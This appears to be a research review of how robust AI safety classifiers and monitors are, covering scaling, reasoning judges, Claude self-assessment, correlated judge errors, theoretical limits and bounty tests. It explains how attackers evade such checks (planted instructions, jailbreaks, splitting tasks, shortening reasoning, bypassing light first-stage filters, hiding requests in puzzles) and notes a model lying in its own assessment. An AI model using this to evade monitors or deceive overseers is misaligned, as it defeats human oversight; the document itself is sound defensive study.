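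With few training runs per size, chance can also distort the trend. Canale's two sets of spam runs gave exponents of 0.65 and 0.55, and individual costs typically differed from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8. Canale calculates that estimating an exponent to within 0.1 from eight sizes spread over a 160-fold range would require knowing the cost at each size to within about 19%. Canale also measured the cost of training Qwen2.5 base models, which have had no training as chatbots, not to echo a user's opinions. The cost of the single run at 72 billion parameters was so high that the exponent from 7 billion upwards was 1.22. Two more runs at that size lowered it to 0.93.

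Forecasts based on small models can also be too optimistic about large ones. If the total cost is a sum of costs for different kinds of failure, each growing at its own rate, the fastest-growing kind eventually dominates. For example, suppose one kind costs 90 units at the starting size and grows as N^0.5, while another costs 10 units and grows as N^1.2. Over the first tenfold increase in size, the total rises from 100 to 443, an exponent of about 0.65. Extrapolating with that exponent gives a cost of about 8,700 at 1,000 times the starting size, but the true cost would be about 42,700.

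Canale's data show signs of such a curve. The spam exponent appeared to rise with size, though chance could explain this (p = 0.06). In the experiments on Qwen2.5 base models, the exponent for correcting one set of undesirable answers, such as those favouring power-seeking, was 0.48 when fitted from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 0.71 when the fit started at 3 billion. Any such curve matters less for output classifiers than for the models they guard, because many classifiers are small. HaloGuard 2.0, with 0.8 billion parameters, is well inside the range Canale analysed.

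The studies' definition of failure also differs from the one that matters for an output classifier. Howe and colleagues' attack success rate includes errors in both directions, so an attack that gets an ordinary email marked as spam counts the same as one that gets a spam email through. Someone attacking an output classifier cares only about getting harmful text through. Retraining could reduce those failures by making the classifier block more text, and a check that overall accuracy stays within two points, like Canale's, might not detect this. Providers need low false positive rates, and an increase from 0.1% to 1% would wrongly block ten times as many answers while lowering accuracy by less than one point.

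## Whether stronger judges and longer reasoning close the gaps

Instead of training a larger classifier, a developer can have a more capable general model judge each answer, or let the judge reason longer before it decides. Longer reasoning is like giving KataGo more search visits, which made most attacks less successful but didn't stop all of them. Most of the evidence on longer reasoning comes from chat models deciding how to respond rather than classifiers deciding what to block.

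### Attacking a model that reasons for longer

In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models that work through hidden intermediate steps before answering. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning and the attacker's effort, and recorded how often attacks succeeded. They did not train the models against these attacks or describe the attacks to them, so any gain came from the extra computation.

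Many of the tasks were artificial, so that it was clear whether an attack had worked. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it give the correct answer plus one, seven times the correct answer, or 42. In some tests, a second language model made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. For a given amount of attacker effort, the success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The success rate also reached zero in most settings when the researchers planted instructions in a web page that the model had to read.

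Harmful requests were the main exception. Zaremba and colleagues gave the attacking model a harmful topic and let it choose any wording, and it succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. They attribute this to a mismatch between the automatic grader and the target's policy. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which often left a question that the policy allowed the target to answer. The researchers compare the target to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but cannot settle what an ambiguous law means just by thinking longer.

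This exception matters a great deal for output classifiers because people often disagree about where harmful text begins. But a classifier also receives the finished answer, and a working procedure for making a weapon is harmful even if the question sounded innocent. Longer reasoning might help a classifier detect such a procedure, but this experiment did not test that.

More reasoning helped against known attacks on clearer cases. The researchers combined 35 published jailbreaks with 60 requests that broke OpenAI's policies and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. These scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with 20 successes at each. If every attempt at a given level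 had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the second number to the first would run from about 1.1 to 3.7. The three middle levels showed no trend.

Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker could make o1-mini more vulnerable by getting it to reason less, though this worked less well on o1-preview. A monitor can flag unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning was also a bad sign. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. The researchers suspect that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, although difficult cases could also explain both the long reasoning and the failures.

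### Where the benefit runs out

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or prompting the model to continue. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%, and from protecting a secret in about 60% of attempts to about 80%. But refusals of harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every length. The prompts in the first two tests gave the model an explicit rule, while the third required it to judge whether a request was harmful.

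Longer reasoning made the models less safe when Wu and colleagues counted harmful text in the reasoning itself. Part of the reason is that longer reasoning, like repeated tries, gives more chances for harmful text to appear. If each token had an independent one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token would be about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. A classifier can avoid the problem by keeping its reasoning hidden, unless it can call outside tools while it reasons. In a simulation of such calls, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

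*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) also finds that the benefit of more reasoning levels off. It splits a harmful aim into fragments that the model has to put together. In the shortest contexts, it reports safe responses in 72% of cases at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. In most failures at low effort, the model combined the fragments but did not recognise the result as harmful. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested nine leading reasoning models under pressure over several turns. Most did better than models without reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked against all nine.

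In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report that the benefit of reasoning fades when attackers can use gradients or images. They argue that reasoning can still help in these cases if the model can understand an unfamiliar input through its familiar parts. Longer reasoning would then complement good training data rather than replace it.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter as well as its length. *RAPO* (2026) found that a small Qwen model refused harmful prompts more often when a larger share of its reasoning concerned safety. This correlation doesn't show that reasoning about safety causes refusals, because a model about to refuse would write more about safety anyway.

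### Reasoning classifiers at a strict threshold

Results on classifiers are less encouraging. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that reasoning made safety classifiers more accurate overall but could reduce the share of harmful text they caught at a low false positive rate. In one case, the model wrongly blocked 15.3% of harmless inputs at its default setting. Raising the threshold would normally reduce these errors, but reasoning pushes scores towards the extremes. The model gave one harmless input a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. If many harmless inputs score as high as harmful ones, no threshold can separate them.

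A classifier could instead reason several times independently and use the share of "harmful" verdicts as its score. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that on general reasoning problems, accuracy rose and then fell as a model extended a single line of thought. A majority vote over several lines gave up to 20% higher accuracy for the same amount of computation. It is an open question whether scoring by vote share would restore useful scores near a strict threshold, and repeated runs of one model may all make the same mistake.

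Reasoning also adds little to average-case performance on current benchmarks. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) presents a single-pass classifier with 395 million parameters that performs about as well as a far larger reasoning model. This could mean that reasoning is unnecessary or that the benchmarks are too easy for it to help. *RealGuard* (2026), which reasons in its internal activations without writing out the steps, had an average F1 score 1.19 points higher than the same 1-billion-parameter model trained only on labels. But the gain came from judging requests and recognising refusals. For judging whether responses were harmful, which is the job of an output classifier, the scores were 79.69 with reasoning and 79.74 without.

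Neither benchmark comparison measures worst-case robustness, which would take a new adversary trained against each classifier.

### Letting the guarded model assess itself

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use a highly capable judge with little extra computation. After each of Claude's responses, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, then explains its assessment in one sentence. Claude has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results, so it only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens. This adds less than 2% to the computation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*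 (2026), a Chinese news report on the method.

At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of high-priority conversations. The stronger classifier was a language model given written instructions. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment improves as models become more capable. 凤凰网 reports that across four models of different sizes, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, also at a 1% false positive rate. It does not describe the test set, so the 96% is not comparable with the 78%.

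When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data for self-assessment, the model caught almost as many violations of the missing kind as before. A general model has already learned what fraud is from its original training, so a gap in the safety data need not become a blind spot. However, the test used ordinary examples of the missing category, and no adversary searched for cases the model still missed.

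The figures of 78% and 94% measure agreement with another classifier, which can hide errors that both make. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the reference classifier flags 900 of them. If self-assessment flags 78% of those, it catches 702. It might catch anywhere from none to all of the 100 that the reference missed, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 70.2% to 80.2%. An attacker would look for conversations among those 100. 凤凰网 reports that Claude learned self-assessment from examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and can inherit that model's blind spots. Zhang and colleagues say the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that other safeguards had missed.

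Agreement on real traffic is also weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts. According to 凤凰网, using self-assessment to block answers in real time lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. That is a reduction of about a third, although self-assessment had caught 78% of the conversations that the reference flagged in ordinary traffic. The two tests measure different things, but the contrast shows why the 78% should not be taken as a measure of worst-case robustness. Attackers can also see which attempts were blocked in real time and try variations.

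Anthropic instead runs the assessments in the background, groups the flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team. Attackers then get no immediate signal to learn from. But a harmful answer has already reached the user by the time anyone reviews it, and an attacker who has found a blind spot triggers no flags. A 1% false positive rate is more tolerable here than for blocking, because a mistaken flag takes up a reviewer's time without interrupting the user.

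### When the judge and the guarded model make the same mistakes

A judge that shares the guarded model's weights may fall for whatever misled the model. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate classifier understands less but has not been through the exchange that persuaded the main model to cooperate. Self-assessment works against such an attack only if the model stops accepting the attacker's framing when it reviews the conversation. A model that deliberately deceived its users would pose a greater risk, since it could also lie in its assessment.

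There is also reason to expect the two to fail on different inputs, because a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* calls this a lack of "metacognitive coherence" and argues that simple additions around a general model could therefore make it much better at catching misuse. Judging a finished answer may also be easier than foreseeing where a request will lead.

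Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much a panel of nine language models gains from its size. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

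k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging across judges cancels only the errors on which they differ, so it cannot remove errors that every judge makes. Checking whether the judges agree doesn't reveal these shared errors either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that shared errors leave no contradiction to detect when they are internally consistent.

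Using a different kind of judge, or one that reasons for longer, may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort, and the correlation persisted with each vendor's more capable models. Some of these errors may come from unclear grading rules or disagreements among the human raters rather than from the models.

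None of these studies measured how often an attack on a guarded model also fools a judge built from it. To measure this, a tester could collect harmful answers that attackers obtained from the guarded model, along with equally harmful answers from a model without safety training. If the judge missed 40% of the attackers' answers but only 5% of the others, it would probably share the guarded model's weakness. The tester could then show the judge the attackers' answers without the messages that produced them. If the miss rate fell towards 5%, the messages would have been misleading the judge, and a judge that sees less context would be safer against this attack.

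### What a capable judge costs

Judging every answer with a separate model as large as the guarded one takes a lot of computation. Suppose a conversation has 700 tokens of prompt and 300 of answer, and the judge reads all 1,000 before writing another 1,000 of reasoning. Each token takes about the same computation to read or write, so the judge triples the total. It also has to either delay the answer or repeat its work as the answer grows. Sharma and colleagues' first classifiers, which did not write out reasoning, added 23.7% to the computation. Self-assessment avoids most of the extra computation because it reuses the guarded model's stored results, which a different model cannot do. But this reuse requires the judge to share the guarded model's weights, which may also cause it to share the model's mistakes.

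Two-stage designs reduce computation by running the more compute-intensive judge selectively. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to heavier ones. If the light stage adds 1% to the guarded model's computation, the heavy stage would add 25% if run on all traffic, and 5% of traffic reaches it, the total is 1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 2.25%. The light stage can use a low threshold because a false alarm usually adds some computation rather than blocking the user.

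But the second stage checks only the answers that the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful answers and the second blocks 95% of those, the system blocks about 93%. Even a perfect second stage could not raise this above 98%, and an attacker who finds a blind spot in the light classifier avoids the capable judge entirely. Sending a random sample of the remaining traffic to the second stage would help the developer find such blind spots, but at a sampling rate of 1%, a harmful answer that the first stage missed would still have a 99% chance of skipping the second.

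## What theory says about closing every gap

Experiments can show that a particular classifier has gaps, but not whether a classifier without any is possible. Some theorists have proved that gaps must remain under certain assumptions, and others have worked out what a classifier would need to close them. Nearly all of this work concerns images or synthetic data and defines a gap as an error within a fixed distance of an ordinary input. Distance is a poorer guide for text, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it.

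### Small error sets in many dimensions

In a space with many dimensions, a set of errors can be tiny and still lie close to almost every point. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved this for their task of telling two concentric spheres apart. Suppose a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, which has radius 1 in n dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

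Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a bell curve below it. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error about 0.10 away on average, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. To double that 0.10, the error rate would have to fall below two in a million.

This is because a random point's coordinate along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, or about 0.045 here, so nearly the whole surface lies close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. Errors are farthest from everything else when they form a single cap around a pole, but even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. One of the team's networks made no errors on 20 million test points, but a guided search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere.

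The bound doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors. The simpler network still misjudged some points after training on a million examples, but it learned a perfect boundary when given unlimited fresh ones. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn note in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) that measuring each point's distance from the centre would solve the task robustly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, says the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

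The nearest equivalent for text counts how many tokens an attacker changes. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier proof that if the parts of an input are statistically independent, an efficient search can find errors by changing a small share of those parts. Words in a sentence depend heavily on one another, so the proof doesn't cover real text.

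Geometry also explains why random testing misses gaps that a guided search finds easily. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved that when an input lies near a locally flat boundary, the chance that random noise pushes it across shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They trained networks to separate pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. For a typical pair, a guided attack worked on about 90% of test images. When they changed each of those images randomly 2,000 times, with changes up to twice as large as the attack, only 0.17% of the images produced an error.

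### Fragile features and scarce examples

A classifier trained for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns an attacker can easily alter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this. Let y be the label, +1 or −1, and let f(x) be a feature, a number computed from the input x. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every x. Features that are useful but not robustly useful raise accuracy but also create gaps an attacker can exploit.

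To show that such features exist, the researchers altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the image with that class, so the labels looked random to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

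The equivalent in text might be a format or vocabulary that usually accompanies dangerous instructions but that a writer can drop without losing the content. However, Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for failures that come from a particular set of weights and do not rely on fragile features. A second classifier trained on the same data would probably share the fragile features but not the bugs, so it would help only against the bugs.

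Learning to ignore fragile features can take many more examples than learning to classify unaltered inputs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions. Without an attacker, one labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy. If an attacker can shift every coordinate by ε, a robust classifier needs roughly ε²√d examples, and no training method can do much better. A single example gives a poor estimate of each coordinate, but the errors mostly cancel when the classifier adds up thousands of coordinates. An attacker can push every coordinate toward the wrong label, so the errors no longer cancel and the classifier needs enough examples to estimate each coordinate well.

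The gap depends on the data. In a second model, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes the attack, so one example is again enough. Text is also discrete, but rounding can't undo an attack that replaces one valid word with another, because the new word is also valid.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a much worse case. Each input has d − 1 coordinates of +1 or −1 and a tiny last coordinate whose sign gives the label. The label is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the other coordinates. An ordinary classifier can always be right by using the last coordinate, but an attacker can erase it. A robust classifier therefore has to learn the arbitrary function, which it can do only one combination of coordinate values at a time. With a million examples and 27 dimensions, the training data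 cover at most 1.5% of the 67 million combinations, and robust accuracy averages less than 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

People can usually explain why a text is dangerous, so harm is not an arbitrary function of the words. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn also proved that if a robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Prach and Lampert's construction is consistent with this result because it allows 2^(2^(d−1)) possible functions, and the logarithm of that number is exponential in d.

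### When robust learning takes too much computation

Even if the data contain enough information to determine a robust classifier, finding it may be infeasible. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task that is easy to learn without robustness and for which a modest number of examples determines a robust classifier. They proved that no efficient method based on averages over the data, including the usual gradient training, can find that classifier. The task hides two well-separated groups of points in a few randomly chosen directions and makes their averages match those of ordinary noise, so the averages reveal almost nothing about which directions were chosen.

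*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to all efficient methods, under a standard cryptographic assumption. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) showed that, in one setting, either an efficient robust classifier can be learned quickly or the task yields new cryptographic tools.

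These theorems prove that such tasks exist, but nobody has shown that recognising harmful text is one of them. People recognise such text fairly well, which suggests that a robust solution exists, though gradient training may not find it.

### Filters for a more powerful model

Cryptography gives a more direct argument against filters. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long series of steps to solve. A standard example is to square a number t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. Someone who knows the prime factors of n can take a shortcut, but cryptographers assume that anyone else needs all t steps.

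In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that can be found only by solving the puzzle. The result looks like random digits. Any program that writes varied, innocent prompts makes random choices, so the attacker can replace those choices with the digits and get an ordinary-looking prompt. The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle in t steps and follows the hidden request. A filter that can't run for t steps can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

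The theorem assumes a model built to look for such messages. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. The theorem does not apply to a filter that can do as much computation as the model, but two further versions do. In these, the model effectively collaborates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key with them or by having a public key that anyone can use to hide requests.

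Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters. For any model, they construct a second model and a definition of harm that makes the second model's outputs harmful. No efficient filter can tell these outputs from the first model's, even if the filter uses more computation than the model. The harmful content is hidden in a puzzle that would take far too long to solve, and the definition of harm assumes the puzzle has been solved.

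This describes consequences that nobody can foresee from the text, such as those of a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. It fits misuse less well, because someone who wants instructions has to be able to read them. A filter with the same abilities as that reader can read them too, unless the reader holds a key that the filter lacks. The theorems also concern filters outside the model, so they don't rule out methods that use its internal activations.

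### Gaps too expensive to find

A classifier can have gaps that no attacker with realistic computing power can exploit. Garg and colleagues proved this by adding a digital signature to every input of a vulnerable classifier. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. The original errors remain, but an attacker who alters an input must forge a new signature to exploit them. Forging one is infeasible under standard assumptions, although an attacker with unlimited computation could do it by trying every possibility. The result also holds in a second construction, where the classifier has to give an answer every time.

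An output classifier can't use this method directly, because a signature detects changes made after someone has signed the text, whereas the guarded model itself writes the harmful answer. The proof shows that the existence of gaps doesn't settle whether a classifier is safe to rely on. But it gives no reason to think that gaps in today's classifiers are hard to find, and searches have often found them with little effort.

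Limiting queries can also make a gap hard to find, depending on how much each reply reveals. Suppose a classifier has one gap among a million equally likely places. If each reply shows only whether an attempt passed, 10,000 attempts have a 1% chance of finding the gap. If each reply also reveals which half of the remaining places contains the gap, 20 attempts are enough. Hiding the classifier's numerical score could therefore help more than sharply reducing the number of queries, unless the attacker already knows roughly where to look.

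Retraining can also help, even if every classifier provably has a gap, because successive versions may have different gaps. Suppose an attacker's search takes 100 days on average, with the same chance of success each day, and the provider replaces the classifier every 10 days. If the gaps in each version are unrelated, the attacker has a working method only about 5% of the time. If the gaps are the same, replacing the classifier doesn't help. KataGo's repeated trouble with rings is a reason not to assume that the gaps are unrelated.

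### Harm that no single output contains

No classifier that reads one output at a time can detect harm that arises only when outputs are combined. For example, a burglar might ask when a shop is empty, which lock it uses and how that type of lock works. Customers, insurers and locksmiths have good reasons to ask these questions, and each answer is harmless by itself, but together the answers give the burglar a plan for breaking in.

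Two outputs can together leak a secret even when neither reveals anything about it on its own. Suppose the secret is one digit of a safe's combination. One output contains a random digit r, and the other contains the secret minus r, with 10 added if the result is negative. Whatever the secret is, each output is equally likely to contain any digit from 0 to 9, so neither reveals anything on its own. Anyone who has both can recover the secret by adding the two digits and subtracting 10 if the sum is 10 or more.

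A classifier of single outputs computes a verdict f(z) from an output z, so it must give the same z the same verdict whoever receives it and whatever they already have. If z is harmless to most people but completes a dangerous set for one, the classifier has to block it for everyone or for no one. Allowing z is not a mistake at the task the developer set. More parameters, data or reasoning can't help, because the input doesn't contain the fact that would change the verdict.

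The remedy is to let the classifier read the whole conversation, or everything an account has received, instead of judging each answer alone. This catches sets of answers given to one account, but not those spread over several accounts, providers or published sources. Combining flags from separate answers doesn't help if each answer is too innocent to be flagged. Reading more also makes false positives harder to avoid, since a security consultant may ask all three of the burglar's questions.

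An attacker who splits a task into harmless questions still needs to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them, which provides some protection. Splitting therefore helps attackers who already have some expertise more than it helps the novices that Anthropic's classifiers mainly target.

### Why smooth fitting may need a large network

The main theoretical argument that scale could help concerns smoothness. A function's Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, so a small L means that small alterations can't move the score far. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered functions with p adjustable parameters that fit n noisy examples in d dimensions. If the function fits the examples more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

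L ≥ √(nd/p)

Fitting n examples in d dimensions takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. With a million examples in 100 dimensions, a network with a million parameters has a Lipschitz constant L of at least about 10. Reducing L to 1 takes about 100 million parameters.

The proof first bounds the probability that one fixed function fits the data by luck. In many dimensions, a smooth function is nearly constant over most inputs, so it rarely takes the two very different values needed to fit random labels. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L². Rearranging this inequality gives the law.

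Size is necessary under these assumptions but not sufficient, because training may settle on a rough function even though a smooth one with about nd parameters exists. The law also assumes noisy labels and a suitable spread of data, and a developer can avoid its conclusion by stopping training before the network fits the noise. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a weaker version, L ≥ √(n/p), for any bounded data. They also proved a lower bound on L that grows as n^(1/d) regardless of the network's size.

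Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee good results on new inputs either. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a smooth function fits its training labels with error below the noise level, its worst-case error on new data must exceed its worst-case error on the training data. Bubeck and Sellke had called the link between these two errors a "fantastic open problem".

Bubeck and Sellke speculated that robust networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The largest networks that researchers had trained robustly by then had about a billion. Such estimates depend on the data's effective dimension, the number of ways in which inputs really vary, and nobody knows this number for harmful text. HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on fewer than 600,000 examples and has at least 1,300 parameters for each one. If the effective dimension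 were below 1,300, HaloGuard would already be large enough under the law, ignoring any earlier training as a language model. The law therefore gives no clear reason to expect a larger output classifier to have fewer gaps.

### What a certificate covers and costs

Certified methods prove that no change within a stated distance of a particular input can alter the verdict. Random smoothing does this by adding noise to many copies of the input and taking the most common verdict. If the two most common verdicts have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

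(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. With σ = 0.125 and probabilities of 99% and 1%, this radius is about 0.29. The guarantee is statistical, because the developer has to estimate the probabilities from samples.

Prach and Lampert note that smoothing usually takes several thousand predictions per input. At HaloGuard 2.0's speed of 0.37 milliseconds per token, even 1,000 copies would take about a third of a second for each token. Sutton and colleagues add that noise is an inefficient way to detect gaps, and that training with it lowered accuracy substantially while doing little for robustness. The objection about detecting gaps applies less to the certificate, because it covers the majority verdict and not the underlying network.

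Lipschitz networks avoid the repeated predictions. Each layer is built so that it can't increase the distance between two inputs, which keeps L at 1 or below for the whole network. If the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by more than √2·ε, no change of size ε can change the prediction. This constraint lowers accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained one design on CIFAR-10 and found that it classified 93.2% of test images correctly when trained for accuracy, while a version trained for robustness was both correct and certified against changes of up to 0.14 in total on 61.7%.

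A shortage of examples limited the researchers' networks more than the shortage of parameters that Bubeck and Sellke's law describes. The networks had enough capacity to fit the training images almost perfectly with a certificate, and their certified accuracy on new images rose by about five percentage points each time the researchers doubled the training data.

For text, the harder problem is choosing what to certify. A guarantee against changes to any five tokens doesn't cover a paraphrase that changes every token. Covering every rewrite that keeps the harm would require a precise definition of harm, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn.

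### Capacity and corrupted examples

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, make the most direct theoretical claim that robustness grows with capacity. They study in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from N examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. An adversary shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ. For a simplified transformer with one layer and no non-linear steps, they prove that the worst-case error is at most

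ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a small remainder

where m is the width of each attention head, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. A larger m makes the model less sensitive to a shift in the task, so the shift that the bound tolerates grows as √m. Quadrupling the width doubles it.

The researchers also tested 21 real models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model labelled examples of safe and unsafe text, flipped some of the labels, and recorded the largest flipped share at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this share was 0.44, 0.51 and 0.59 for the Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Moving from the 0.5-billion to the 1.5-billion model doubled m, which under an exact square-root rule should multiply the tolerated shift by 1.41, but the measured share rose by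 a factor of only 1.16. With four examples, the share was 0.60 for the 3-billion model and 0.57 for the 7-billion one. The researchers attribute this reversal to the smaller model having more layers.

Tolerated shares of flipped labels above one half are hard to interpret as robust learning. Once half the labels in a two-way task are wrong, the examples no longer indicate which label is which, so a model that still scores 70% must be relying on something else, such as its prior associations with the words "safe" and "unsafe". The paper also reports flipping at most half the labels, which leaves the higher figures unexplained. Across all 21 models, the tolerated share had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on unflipped examples, so much of the apparent effect of capacity may be better ordinary performance.

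The experiment also flipped labels in the prompt, whereas someone attacking an output classifier searches for text that the trained classifier misjudges. Zhang and colleagues describe the tests on real models as qualitative evidence and leave tests against real adversarial prompts to future work.

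## What tests of deployed output classifiers have found

Testing is needed to show whether deployed classifiers have gaps that attackers can find with the resources they have. Anthropic has published the most detailed tests, beginning with those of Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025. Most of the tests cover whole systems, in which an input filter and the guarded model's own refusals also stop attacks, so few results measure the output classifier alone.

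### Training data from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules defining which kinds of content are permitted and which are forbidden. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues had a language model without safety training write requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. They translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. Contractors supplied harmless text to help reduce false positives.

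If a new threat appears, the developer can add a rule and generate examples within days instead of waiting for real ones. This addresses the kind of shortage that probably caused KataGo's trouble with rings, but only for kinds of harmful text that somebody has thought of.

The output classifier learns to predict the label of the complete answer from each partial answer. If sₜ is its score at token t, the prediction that training corrects is

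pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Early on, each token's own score counts, which keeps training stable. Later, the highest score so far counts, so an answer with scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 stays at 0.7. That matches how the system works in use, since it cannot take back a decision to stop an answer.

### The bounty and the public challenge

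Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants knew how the system was built and, for most of the programme, could submit a second time after learning which of their first answers had enough detail. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate also relies on participants' own reports of their hours and may be too high.

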